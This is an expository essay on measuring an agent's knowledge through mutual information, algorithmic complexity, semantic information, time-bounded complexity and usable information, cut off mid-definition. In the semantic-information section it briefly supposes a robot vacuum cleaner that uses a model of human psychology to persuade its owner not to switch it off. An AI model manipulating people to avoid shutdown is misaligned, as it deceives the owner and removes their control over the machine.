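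Philosophers once commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and an older example makes the same point. A traveller sees a mirage and believes there is water at that spot. There happens to be water there, hidden under a rock. The belief is true and the traveller has a good reason for it, yet it seems wrong to say that the traveller knows there is water. Philosophers have proposed many further conditions, for example that a reliable process produced the belief, that the fact caused it, or that the belief would have been different if the facts had been. In 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a recipe for defeating such proposals. It starts with a justified belief that meets the new condition but is false, and then changes the story so that the belief turns out to be true by luck.

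I(a:w) includes none of these conditions, and it doesn't require belief or justification. Thompson's view seems more reasonable for an object than for an agent. A book can contain an accurate account of a coast even if its author invented the whole account, but few people would say that the author knew the coast.

Levin's conservation law makes this kind of luck very improbable for a long record, but it doesn't exclude luck in choosing a source. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 atlases with identical covers, and only one is accurate. A traveller picks an atlas at random, happens to get the accurate one, and memorises its million bits. The traveller's memory then has about a million bits of information about the world. The law allows this because the information was already in the shop. The traveller would have believed an inaccurate atlas just as readily, so many philosophers would deny that the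 traveller knows what the world is like. A high score is good evidence that information reached the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent could tell a good source from a bad one.

To detect this kind of luck, an investigator must consider what would have happened if the traveller had picked another atlas. That again requires a set of possible cases, and a graded answer also requires a probability for each case.

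### Readiness for action

One commenter accepts mutual information as a basic form of knowledge and would add goals later. On this view, any physical object can know something, and even a screw has a kind of know-how because it fits into holes of the right size. An object learns if experience increases the range of situations in which it meets some goal, and information is accessible relative to that goal if it contributes to this increase. An event near a sleeping person that slightly rearranges a few of their cells gives them mutual information with the event, but that information may never help with any of their goals.

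Flint liked the plan to start simply. He had also come to think that knowledge has a lot to do with usefulness for a goal, but replied that this would require defining a goal. He is interested in what he calls "action-readiness". He would worry less about a robot vacuum cleaner that had only recorded videos of people than about one with a working model of their psychology.

duck_master then proposed that knowledge is ready for action when its representation is simple enough for an agent to act on without much difficulty. Flint doubted that simplicity was enough. Notches in a piece of wood that trace the moon's path over many nights are a very simple representation, but they are less useful than a textbook of Newtonian mechanics, even one stored in a complicated file format.

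In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, another post in the sequence, Flint tries to define knowledge by its effect on behaviour. His first example is a computer that searches the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. At first, the computer has about the same chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it settles on an estimate, that chance becomes high if the satellite is there and low if it is anywhere else. Gaining knowledge has made the computer's success depend more on how the world is.

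This suggests a test in which Flint "kidnaps" an agent, puts it into many environments similar to its own, and measures how much worse it does than if it had been there all along. Suppose a go-kart with a camera and a planning system is about to enter a right-hand bend. We freeze the world, replace the bend with a left-hand one, and let the kart continue. It has already begun to prepare for a right turn, so it does worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend from the start. A simpler kart, which drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects its course, does equally well in both cases, so by this test it had no knowledge of the bend. Adding a device that records everything around the simpler kart doesn't change the result.

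The test doesn't require reading the agent's memory. It also handles the flipped map well, because a captain who relied on that map would behave differently from one with a correct map, and Flint could compare their results. But someone has to choose the other environments and decide what counts as doing well. If the agents being compared respond differently in different environments, those choices can affect which one appears to know more.

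Flint himself rejects the definition because of another case, in which a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on it, so by this test no knowledge was accumulating on board. Yet anyone who had boarded the ship could have seen an accurate map taking shape. A commenter replied that the crew had been gathering information and lost it when they died. Flint agreed that knowledge was lost, but pointed out that the ship must have had it first. He imagines the ship sailing, unknown to those on board, into a storm that is certain to destroy it. The map still seems to contain knowledge, even though there was never any real prospect that anyone would use it.

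The map's shared information with the world, I(a:w), is the same whether the ship reaches port or sinks. This is the main attraction of a measure that ignores how the information is used.

The commenters on the post tried to keep a link to action without requiring that anyone act. One suggested that we call the map knowledge because we expect people to be able to read maps. To predict this from the positions of atoms, we would need a model of who might come across the map. Another commenter noted that the argument for the ship also applies to the go-kart's recorder, since someone could retrieve it and find accurate data. This commenter proposed measuring knowledge relative to a particular agent. A parchment contains usable knowledge of the coast for a helmsman if three things are true:

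- The helmsman steers differently when the parchment is different.
- Without the parchment, the ship would reach its destination from fewer starting situations.
- Seeing the coast itself adds little for a helmsman who has the parchment, but would add a lot for one who doesn't.

If nobody is using a map, the commenter would ask whether a small change, such as carrying it onto the ship, would make these things true. But a helmsman on the other side of the world would have no use for the map even if someone delivered it. The change would then have to include the helmsman's goal, and the commenter left the proposal unfinished there.

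### Does losing the information do any harm?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, offer a formal test of usefulness in which the only goal is survival. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing. The test compares what happens with and without that information:

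1. Start with a joint probability distribution over the states of the system and its environment, and follow both for a chosen time.
2. Calculate the system's "viability" at the end. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of its Shannon entropy, so viability is high if the system has probably stayed within a small set of states.
3. Go back to the start and scramble the correlation. The system and the environment each keep their own distribution, but the state of one now gives no information about the state of the other.
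4. Follow both again and compare the two viabilities.

Suppose we swap rocks between fields. After a year they are no more likely to have crumbled into dust than if we had left them in place, so their information about their own fields has almost no value. The same is true of hurricanes if we move them to other places with warm water and cool air and check them an hour later. But if we moved birds that have stored food for the winter to random forests, they could no longer find the food and would be more likely to starve, so their memories of where they hid it have a high value.

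To measure how much of the information is useful, Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble it partially. They merge some states of the environment so that the system can no longer distinguish them, and look for the scramble that removes the most mutual information without changing viability. The mutual information that remains is the amount of semantic information. In their computer model, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places and knows which one contains food, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The agent can eat anything in its own place or the next one, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle places. Merging them leaves about 1.37 bits, all of which affect its survival.

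*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a simulated forager that moves across a plane, burns fuel, and turns towards any food it detects. The researchers added random errors to the forager's direction and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 error levels. Small errors hardly changed its average lifetime, but beyond a critical level, the average fell steadily as the errors grew.

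This threshold follows from simple geometry. If a forager detects food 10 metres away and can collect anything within 1 metre of its path, it can be off by up to about 5.7 degrees on either side and still get the food. Choosing a direction this accurately takes about 5 bits. A perfect sensor would provide unlimited information, since an exact direction has infinitely many digits, but the forager would have no use for anything beyond those 5 bits.

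These methods can also account for error, which I(a:w) can't. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a mutant bacterium that detects the direction of food and swims away from it. The bacterium would be better off without this information, so the information has negative value, which they treat as a form of misrepresentation. The bacterium is like the captain who reads the flipped map as if it were correct. The methods also give a sensible result for the casing, since scrambling its imprint of the objects would not make it fall apart.

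But this test again requires a full prior, because it needs a joint distribution over the starting states of the system and its environment, and the probabilities of each change of state. The investigator must also choose the boundary, the length of time and the measure of viability. Sowinski and colleagues could reduce the distribution to the forager's direction, whether it had a target, and the position of the nearest food, because they had designed the simulation and knew that food was equally likely to appear in any direction. They describe viability as belonging to the system itself, unlike a goal that an outsider assigns. Kolchinsky and Wolpert more cautiously say that the scientist chooses the viability function, though they argue that survival is a much more universal standard than most goals.

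They also suggest making the other choices less subjective by looking for the boundary, timescale and starting distribution that give the system the most semantic information. This search might even be a way to detect agents. They leave it for future work. The starting distribution it finds would describe the conditions in which the system's information helps it most, which may not be the conditions it is actually in.

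Using I(a:w) instead of Shannon's measure would still require these choices. To scramble a single memory, the investigator must replace its contents, and the result depends on the replacement. A replacement drawn from the universal prior would usually be a short, simple string. A machine that started with such a memory might break down for reasons unrelated to what it had known about the world.

The sinking ship is a problem for this test too. If the storm is certain to destroy the ship within the chosen time, scrambling the map can't affect the ship's survival, so by this test the map contains no semantic information. Likewise, the robot vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology would not count as semantic information as long as it had no effect on how long the machine lasted. It would start to count if the machine used it to persuade its owner not to switch the machine off, but the owner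 would want to know about the model before then.

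## Can complexity tell a model from a mere recording?

Flint would worry more about a robot vacuum cleaner that models human psychology than about one that only records people. But mutual information doesn't capture this difference, as he points out in *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*. Turning recordings into a model can't raise a machine's mutual information with the world, because the machine makes no new observations. Deleting the recordings afterwards usually lowers it. In a comment summarising Flint's posts, Rohin Shah concludes that, by this measure, a video camera that never stops recording would accumulate much more knowledge than a human.

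The algorithmic measure has the same defect, because by Levin's conservation law a model can gain only the information contributed by the program that computes it. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) gives a version of the law that removes even this gain by including the program as an extra input on both sides of the comparison.

Flint's other puzzle, that a random string can be as complex as a statement of the laws of physics, has a similar source. Complexity combines patterns and accidents in a single number. In the 1970s Kolmogorov proposed a way to count them separately.

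### Pattern and accident in 10,000 coin tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and someone tosses it 10,000 times and gets 7,000 heads. Let x be the string of results. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) describes strings like this in two parts. The first part gives the number of heads, and the second gives the position of x in an ordered list of all strings with the same length and number of heads.

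The number of heads lies between 0 and 10,000, so 14 bits are enough for the first part. The second part needs

log₂ (10,000 choose 7,000) ≈ 8,806 bits.

Shannon's formula gives almost the same figure. The entropy of one toss is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.881 bits, so the entropy of 10,000 tosses is about 8,813 bits. The two-part description takes about 8,820 bits, compared with 10,000 for writing out the results. For almost all such strings, no description is much shorter.

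More generally, a model of x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. A two-part code first describes the set and then picks out x from it, at a total cost of

K(S) + log₂ |S|

where |S| is the number of strings in the set. This total can't be less than K(x) by more than a constant, because the two parts together are a description of x. The table compares four models of the tosses. As before, it leaves out the length of the string and a few fixed instructions.

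| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the remaining data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 10,000 tosses | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All strings with 7,000 heads | 14 | 8,806 | 8,820 |
| One of 2^4,000 equal slices of that list | 4,014 | 4,806 | 8,820 |
| x alone | 8,820 | 0 | 8,820 |

The Kolmogorov structure function gives the best that a model can do at each level of complexity:

h(k) = the smallest log₂ |S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k

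For the tosses, h falls from 10,000 to about 8,806 as k rises to 14. After that, each extra bit in the model saves only one bit in the data, until h reaches zero at k = 8,820.

A model is a sufficient statistic for x if its two-part total is close to K(x). The last three models in the table all qualify. The minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest such model, which here is the set of all strings with 7,000 heads. The more complex models only move accidents of this run from the second part into the first. In a survey that Semenov and colleagues quote, the minimal model of the Mona Lisa would describe the painting "up to brush strokes".

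Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that, at each level of model complexity, the model with the shortest total description is one in which the data look as typical as possible. This holds for every string, not just most.

### Sophistication, effective complexity and depth

In 1988, Moshe Koppel defined a measure called sophistication from the size of the first part. Suppose a program P halts on every input and prints the string x when given data D. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest such P for which P and D together are at most c bits longer than the shortest description of x. Koppel described it as the least planning that must have gone into producing the string. Sophistication is low for a million zeros, which need only a short program, and for random strings, whose descriptions consist almost entirely of data.

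Without the halting condition, P could be a short fixed program that runs whatever program it receives as D, and every string would have almost no sophistication.

Sophistication can depend heavily on the allowance c, and *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that Koppel's definition may therefore be unstable. Suppose the shortest description of a string uses a 5,000-bit program, and another description, 10 bits longer in total, uses a 100-bit program. The sophistication is 5,000 if c is 9 and 100 if c is 10. In 2009 Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proposed coarse sophistication, which adds the excess length to the program length instead of limiting the excess. In this example, the first description scores 5,000 + 0 and the second 100 + 10, so the coarse sophistication is the lower score, 110.

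Effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd presented in 1996, is the length of a concise description of an object's regularities. They represent the regularities by a probability distribution for which the object is typical, and measure the random part by the distribution's entropy. For the coin, the distribution could be "independent tosses with a 0.7 chance of heads". Stating the chance to two decimal places takes about 7 bits, and the tosses then take 8,813, for the same total of 8,820. Using sets or distributions as models gives the same results up to a logarithmic error.

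Charles Bennett's logical depth (1988) counts computing steps instead of bits. A string's depth is the shortest running time of any nearly incompressible program that prints it. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, quote Bennett's example of a table giving the positions of the moon and planets every day for a hundred years. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating the daily positions. A random string is shallow because the quickest way to produce it is to store it in the program and print it.

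The table below shows how these measures treat three strings when the analyst considers only ordinary models, such as "objects moving about in steady light, plus camera noise".

| | Footage of a street | Physics textbook | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Enormous, and mostly camera noise | Perhaps two million bits | About its full length |
| Sophistication | The bits that describe the scene | The bits that describe its language and subject | Near zero |
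| Effective complexity | The same, for the regularities that count | The same, for the regularities that count | Near zero |
| Logical depth | High if the scene took a long process to produce | High if it includes results of long calculations | Low |

All three newer measures correctly rank noise lowest, but they don't guarantee that the textbook ranks above the footage. A busy street may take tens of millions of bits to describe even without the camera noise, and the textbook can't have more structure than its two million bits.

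The three measures also don't solve Flint's puzzle about the laws of physics. If someone compresses a statement of the laws into the shortest possible program, say 10,000 bits long, that program is itself incompressible, so all three measures treat it like 10,000 coin tosses. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that the shortest program for a string always resembles coin tosses in this way, even when the string has no simple model. Only a comparison with the world, as in Thompson's formula, separates the laws from noise, so a definition of knowledge needs to include such a comparison.

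### Scoring only the pattern

One candidate definition keeps algorithmic mutual information but replaces the world w with the structural part of its description, the minimal sufficient statistic S. The agent's knowledge is then I(a:S).

Suppose the world consists of 1,000 coins, each tossed 1,000 times. Each coin has a favoured side, chosen at random, on which it lands with probability 0.7. We allow only models that specify each coin's favoured side and treat the tosses as otherwise independent. Describing the model S then takes about 1,000 bits, one for each coin, and describing the tosses given S takes about 881,000 more.

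| Agent's memory | I(a:w) | I(a:S) |
|---|---|---|
| All one million tosses | 882,000 | 1,000 |
| The first toss of each coin | 1,000 | about 119 |
| The favoured side of each coin | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 unrelated random bits | 0 | 0 |

The new score separates the second and third agents, which the old score could not do. Both have 1,000 bits of information about the world, but a single toss provides only about 0.12 bits about which side a coin favours.

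It also removes the camera's huge lead, but the result is only a tie. A short program can take a majority vote over each coin's tosses, so the complete recording contains all the information in the model. The same holds for harder patterns, because the score doesn't count computation time. Even if physicists needed centuries to find the laws behind some footage, a short program could search through all the theories in an agreed class and keep the one with the shortest two-part total.

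We could instead divide the score by the complexity of the agent's memory. The recording would then get about 0.1% and the list of favoured sides 100%. But a physicist who had also memorised a million telephone numbers would score far below a slip of paper containing one correct law.

Splitting the agent's state instead of the world's doesn't work either. If only the structural part of the agent's memory counts, the complete recording still scores 1,000, because its structure is the list of favoured sides. But the agent that stores only this list scores zero, because the list by itself looks like random bits.

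Based on Bennett's idea, an agent could get credit for the computation its memory saves. An agent that stores the model would then get more credit than one that stores the recording whenever extracting the model from the recording takes a lot of computation. This requires a measure that counts computing time, as epiplexity does. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines epiplexity, a recent relative of sophistication, for observers with limited computing power.

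### Which regularities count?

The philosopher James McAllister argued in 2003 that effective complexity has no unique value. For data about the physical world, the value depends on what investigators want to know. An hourly temperature record, for instance, contains a daily cycle, a yearly cycle, a slow trend and the effects of storms. A climate scientist may treat the storms as noise, while a weather forecaster is mainly interested in them. For a string with no physical interpretation, McAllister argued, the value is close to zero, equal to the string's full complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the rule for picking out the regular part.

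Two-part codes offer a reply to the first half of this argument. A regularity belongs in the model if including it shortens the total description, whatever anyone's interests are. In a long enough temperature record, the two cycles and the trend would all qualify. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) likewise credits sophistication with avoiding an arbitrary choice. To measure the paper's alternative, "apparent complexity", someone must first choose how to smooth out the details of a picture.

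But the rule still depends on which models are allowed, as the 1,000 coins show. Suppose we also allow the model "each coin favours heads or tails with equal probability, and lands on its favoured side 70% of the time". It takes only a few dozen bits. The favoured sides move into the second part, at one bit per coin, so the total is still about 882,000 bits. This simpler model is therefore the minimal sufficient statistic. It is in effect a prior over the favoured sides, which now all count as noise, so an agent that knew all 1,000 of them would score about zero.

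The same holds beyond coins. Vereshchagin and Shen show that if a string comes from a simple probability distribution, that distribution is almost certainly a good model of it. Suppose the laws of physics are short, and a computer can calculate the probability they give to any history of the world. The laws alone would then be a sufficient model of the actual history. The facts of human psychology would belong to the second part of the description, along with the camera noise, and the vacuum would get almost no credit for modeling them.

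### Two recordings with the same explanation

Strings with large minimal sufficient statistics exist mathematically, but the contents of these models are surprising. Vereshchagin and Shen imagine digitising a dusty, scratched old recording. One would hope that the minimal sufficient statistic describes the original sound and the general character of the noise, and leaves the exact noise to the second part of the description. Finding it would then amount to restoring the recording.

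A theorem undermines the hope that complexity can tell a model from a mere recording. A search through all programs can list every string of complexity at most m in the order it finds them. Let N(m) be the number of strings on the list, which is roughly 2^m. We can write N(m) as a sum of different powers of two and cut the list into blocks of those sizes, from largest to smallest. If a string x is on the list, the block that contains it is a model of x. If that block has 2^j strings, the first m − j binary digits of N(m) are enough to locate it, and j more bits pick out x. The total is about m bits, which is the best possible when m equals K(x), the complexity of x.

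The information in such a block has almost nothing to do with x. Up to a logarithmic error, a block of complexity i contains the same information as N(i), the number of strings with complexity at most i. This number helps determine which programs eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem. Anyone who knows N(i) can run all programs until N(i) such strings have appeared, and then know that no more will.

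If the structure function falls steeply just before it reaches the minimal sufficient statistic, every minimal sufficient statistic for x, including the model we wanted, contains the same information as these blocks. Two unrelated recordings whose models have the same complexity could then yield the same "explanation", which Vereshchagin and Shen write "looks like a failure".

For real recordings, the more immediate problem is that the model is almost empty. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, notes that the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic of a string x exceeds the amount of information x has about the halting problem by at most a logarithmic term. Epstein and Levin (2011), in *Sets Have Simple Members*, call strings with a lot of this information "exotic" and say, in line with Levin's conservation law, that there is no way to generate them. Levin's Independence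 Postulate extends this to everything in the physical world that short instructions can locate. If the postulate is true, footage and textbooks have almost no structural part when every model is allowed, which is the first of McAllister's three outcomes for bare strings.

### Stricter models

Vereshchagin and Shen discuss a repair that changes what it means for two strings to contain the same information. They call a model strong if a short program that halts on every input can compute it from x. In effect, a strong model is one class in a simple scheme that sorts strings into separate classes, such as by their first 2,000 bits.

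The repair can distinguish natural models from unnatural ones. One theorem considers strings made of a structured half followed by a random half, for which the natural model, "all strings with this first half", is strong. For some of these strings, no block from the list of simple strings is both strong and close to the natural model in size and complexity. Another theorem supports the idea of restoration. If a minimal sufficient statistic is strong, a short program that always halts can compute it from any other sufficient statistic, so someone who has removed part of the noise doesn't need the original recording.

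However, some strings have no strong model nearly as good as their best ordinary one, and certain sets consist almost entirely of such strings. Strong models also don't help with the 1,000 coins. The model that treats the favoured sides as noise is also strong, because it is so short that a program can simply contain it.

Epstein recommends restricting the models instead. A class that fits every string we could ever meet is like a theory that no observation could refute, so we learn nothing about a particular string from the fact that the class fits it. Statisticians who use two-part codes already limit themselves to a narrow class, such as models in which each symbol depends only on the few before it.

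If we restrict the class of models, the structural part can again be large and about the world, but someone has to choose the class. If the investigator of the 1,000 coins allows only models that specify a fixed favoured side for each coin, the agent that knows them all scores 1,000. If the investigator also allows the model that leaves the sides to chance, the same agent scores about zero. The total description length is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to choose the class.

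## What changes when computing time is limited?

K(w|a) is the length of the shortest program that computes w from a, however long that program takes to run. A memory can therefore get full credit for facts that would take billions of years to extract from it. A time limit removes some of this credit, but several of the theorems that made I(a:w) attractive no longer hold under it.

### Hashes, ciphers and π

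Suppose a robot makes 5,000 observations, each a random string of 200 bits, so the full record w is a million bits long. The robot keeps only a cryptographic hash of each observation, a 256-bit string that is quick to compute from the observation. Nobody knows how to recover an observation from its hash except by trying candidates. There are 2^56 times as many possible hashes as possible observations, so two observations almost never share a hash.

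A short program can recover w from the fingerprints by trying the 2^200 possible observations for each fingerprint until one matches. K(w|a) is therefore close to zero, and I(a:w) is about a million bits, the same as for a plain copy. But the search would take about 10^64 hash computations. In the discussion under Flint's opening post, duck_master describes a computer that stores hashes of everything it observes. duck_master accepts that the computer has knowledge, but doesn't call it actionable, because acting on it would require breaking the hashes.

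If the robot stores a single hash of the whole record, I(a:w) is only 256 bits. The hash rules out all but one in 2^256 of the possible records but doesn't reveal any observation.

Another robot encrypts its record with a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random key into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. The robot stretches a 256-bit key to a million bits, XORs them with w, stores the result and deletes the key. If the key were random and as long as the record, the score would fall to zero. With the short key, a program that prints w from the robot's memory has to contain only the generator and 256 bits of key, so I(a:w) is still more than 999,000 bits, even though the memory looks like noise to anyone without the key.

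The measure underestimates what an agent knows when its memory holds digits of π. A billion decimal digits of π fill about 3.3 billion bits of memory, but a short program can calculate them, so K(a) is perhaps a few hundred bits. Since I(a:w) can't be much larger than K(a), the memory has at most a few hundred bits of information about anything, including a printed table of the same digits. Yet a robot with these digits in memory could look up the 900-millionth digit at once, while a robot with a blank memory would have to calculate it.

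### Learning mathematics

A short program can find a theorem's proof from its statement, just as a short program can compute the digits of π, even if the shortest proof is a million bits long. The program goes through all possible proofs in order of length, checks each one, and prints the first that proves the statement. It contains the axioms and the rules for checking proofs, and its length is the same for every theorem. K(proof|statement) is therefore at most a constant, and a mathematician who finds the proof after years of work adds almost nothing to the complexity of what they already had in mind.

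duck_master gave two examples of such knowledge in 2021. One was the product 384,384 × 20,201, which duck_master had no idea of on waking up, and then found with a calculator to be 7,764,941,184. A fixed multiplication program computes the product from the factors, so K barely changes. The other was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. duck_master didn't know whether it was true, false or independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, and offered made-up odds of 70%, 20% and 10%. It was still an open problem then. A proof, found with the help of AI, followed in November 2026.

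The proof-searching program would also have found a proof if started in 2021, given enough time, so by this measure mathematicians gained almost nothing in November 2026. By Shannon's measure they gained little more, since at duck_master's odds the news that the hypothesis is true provides log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.5 bits. Even those odds break the rules of probability, under which anything that follows from the axioms should already have had a probability of 1. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

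Finzi and colleagues give a similar example from machine learning. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are short, so a short program could reproduce the trained network if the random choices in training came from a pseudorandom generator. Yet the network takes up megabytes and plays better than any human. They think it would clearly be wrong to conclude that AlphaZero learned little or nothing.

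### Putting a clock on the program

Kolmogorov had already proposed a remedy in his 1965 paper. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, and K^t(x|y) is defined the same way for programs that also receive y as input. Lee and Romashchenko (2005), in *Resource Bounded Symmetry of Information Revisited*, note that changing the reference machine still changes the program length by at most a constant, but can also multiply the running time by a factor of about log t.

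The matching measure of what an agent knows is

K^t(w) − K^t(w|a)

Suppose the limit allows a million tries for each of the robot's 5,000 hashes. A program can then contain 180 bits of each observation and find the other 20 by testing all 2^20 (about a million) possibilities against the hash. This saves 20 bits per observation, so the robot scores 100,000 bits instead of a million, as long as nobody knows a better way to attack the hash. Each doubling of the time limit adds 5,000 bits.

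Levin's Kt complexity, from 1973, has no fixed limit. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂(steps) among programs p that print x

Doubling a program's running time thus counts as much as adding one bit to its length. This is sensible when searching for a program, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates. But it penalizes running time far too little in the case of the robot with the hashes. Reversing all of them takes about 10^64 hash computations, and the logarithm of that number is only about 212, so the robot would score more than 999,000 bits for a record that nobody could ever read.

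Neither version works for the encrypted record, because neither accounts for the difficulty of finding a program that decrypts it. A program that contains the 256-bit key can decrypt the record in moments, so K^t(w|a) is still only a few hundred bits plus the length of the generator. Cryptographers account for this difficulty by requiring an attacker to choose a program before the key is drawn at random, but that brings back a probability distribution, at least over keys.

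For π, the score depends almost entirely on the time limit. A desktop computer can calculate a billion digits within minutes. If the limit is much shorter than that, but long enough to copy the digits from memory, storing them raises the score by up to 3.3 billion bits. If the limit is long enough to calculate the digits, storing them raises the score by almost nothing.

Levin's conservation law no longer holds in its original form. This is an advantage, because thinking can now count as learning. A robot that spent years reversing its hashes could raise its score from 100,000 bits to a million without making any new observations. Fast processing still adds little, because if a short program can turn one memory into another well within the time limit, anything that someone could quickly read from the second memory was nearly as easy to read from the first.

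### Multiplying and factoring

A time limit also breaks the symmetry of information. For example, two random 1,000-bit primes determine their product, and the product determines the primes, so without a time limit the pair and the product each contain nearly 2,000 bits of information about the other. With a limit, multiplying the primes is still easy, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such a large product on an ordinary computer. If a program with k extra bits of information could quickly find the primes from the product, anyone could factor the product by trying all 2^k possibilities for those bits. So if factoring is hard, k must be large, and the product provides k fewer bits of information about the primes than the primes provide about the product.

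The robot's hashes show why this matters for a definition of knowledge. Without a time limit, three formulas for mutual information gave nearly the same answer. With a limit of a million tries per hash, they give:

| Formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| K^t(w) − K^t(w\|a) | 1,000,000 − 900,000 | 100,000 |
| K^t(a) − K^t(a\|w) | 1,000,000 − 0 | 1,000,000 |
| K^t(a) + K^t(w) − K^t(a,w) | 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 − 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

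Only the first formula measures what someone could read from the agent's memory. The second measures how well the world predicts the memory, and this prediction is easy because hashing is fast. The third, which has the form of I(a:w), also fails because a program that prints the pair can start from w and compute the hashes.

The original proof of symmetry involves listing every string that some short program pairs with x, which generally takes exponential time. Lee and Romashchenko point out that the proof still works if programs may run for exponential time. The difficulty arises with polynomial time, where the number of steps may grow only as a fixed power of the input length, such as n² or n³. Theorists usually treat this as the boundary of practical computation. In this setting, the hard half of symmetry is the claim that for every polynomial p there is a polynomial q such that, for all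 strings x and y with a total length of n,

K^q(x) + K^q(y|x) ≤ K^p(x,y) + O(log n)

*Symmetry of Information and One-Way Functions* (Longpré and Mocas, 1993) and *On Symmetry of Information and Polynomial Time Invertibility* (Longpré and Watanabe, 1995) showed that this claim is false if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given its output for a random input, every efficient algorithm has a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom generators all depend on such functions. The proof generalises the argument about the primes. If symmetry held, a few extra bits would be enough to recover the input from the output, and an attacker could try every combination of those bits.

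Longpré and Watanabe also proved that symmetry holds if P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That left a gap, because P = NP is a stronger assumption than the absence of one-way functions. *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information* (Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues, 2023) closed this gap for typical pairs of strings. It uses a probabilistic complexity, pK^t(x), in which programs can read a public random string of t bits. pK^t(x) is the smallest k such that, for at least two thirds of these random strings, some k-bit program prints x within t steps.

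Their theorem concerns any efficient random process that produces pairs of n-bit strings. One-way functions do not exist if and only if, for every such process and every polynomial q, there is a polynomial p such that

pK^t(x,y) ≥ pK^t(x|y) + pK^t(y) − log t

with probability at least 1 − 1/q(n), for every computable time limit t(n) ≥ p(n) and all large enough n. "One-way functions" here include those that are secure only at infinitely many input lengths.

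A second theorem in the paper, more directly relevant to knowledge, uses rK^t(x), the length of the shortest randomised program that prints x within t steps with probability at least two thirds. If attackers with slightly more than polynomial time could reverse every candidate one-way function, then for most pairs from any efficient random process, rK^t(x|y) would exceed K(x|y) by only about log t, with t also slightly more than polynomial. Time limits would then make little difference, and the original I(a:w) would be a fair measure of what someone could extract from a memory. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, a follow-up from 2024, proves that symmetry for rK^t at infinitely many lengths is equivalent to the absence of one-way functions in ordinary polynomial time.

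These theorems describe what happens as strings get longer, so they can't settle how much of one particular memory is readable. Calculating K^t may not be feasible either. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, no efficient randomised algorithm gets K^t right for more than a fraction 1 − 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. The theorem applies to every polynomial time limit at least slightly greater than the string's length. So if good ciphers exist, the investigator has no fast method that calculates K^t correctly for nearly all strings.

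### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made a similar change to Shannon's measure. Their "predictive V-information" allows only predictors from a chosen family V, such as all neural networks of a certain size. Each predictor f takes an input X, or a blank, and gives a probability to every possible value of Y. The definitions are

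H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y) is the same as H_V(Y|X) but with a blank input. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is Shannon mutual information, as *Conditional probing* (2021) notes.

Suppose a machine's memory holds the results of two fair coin tosses, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Let V contain only predictors that multiply each stored bit by a fixed weight, add the results and turn the total into a probability. No choice of weights helps, because either bit alone is no use for predicting Y, so I_V is zero. If the machine XORs the two bits and stores the answer as a third bit, I_V rises to 1 bit, while Shannon's measure is 1 bit before and after.

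Xu and colleagues describe this as creating information through computation, which violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead argues that computation only makes existing information more usable. The two sides agree on the numbers, so they disagree only about which quantity to call "information". I_V is more useful to Flint's owner than Shannon's figure, because a robot vacuum cleaner can act only on what its own circuits can extract.

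V-information is also fairly easy to estimate. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) trains two models, one with the input and one without, and compares their losses. But the definition averages over a joint distribution of X and Y, so it needs the prior that the algorithmic approach was meant to avoid. Someone must also choose V. Finzi and colleagues add that V limits the effort of using a predictor but not the effort of finding it. If the key to a cipher never changes and V contains the predictor with that key built in, the encrypted record counts as fully usable.

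### Epiplexity

In January 2026 Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can find in data. It is based on a two-part code, like sophistication, but the model must be fast. Within T steps, a model P must be able to calculate the probability of any given string, and also to produce random strings with those probabilities. For a random variable X, which is usually a whole dataset, P\* is the model that minimises

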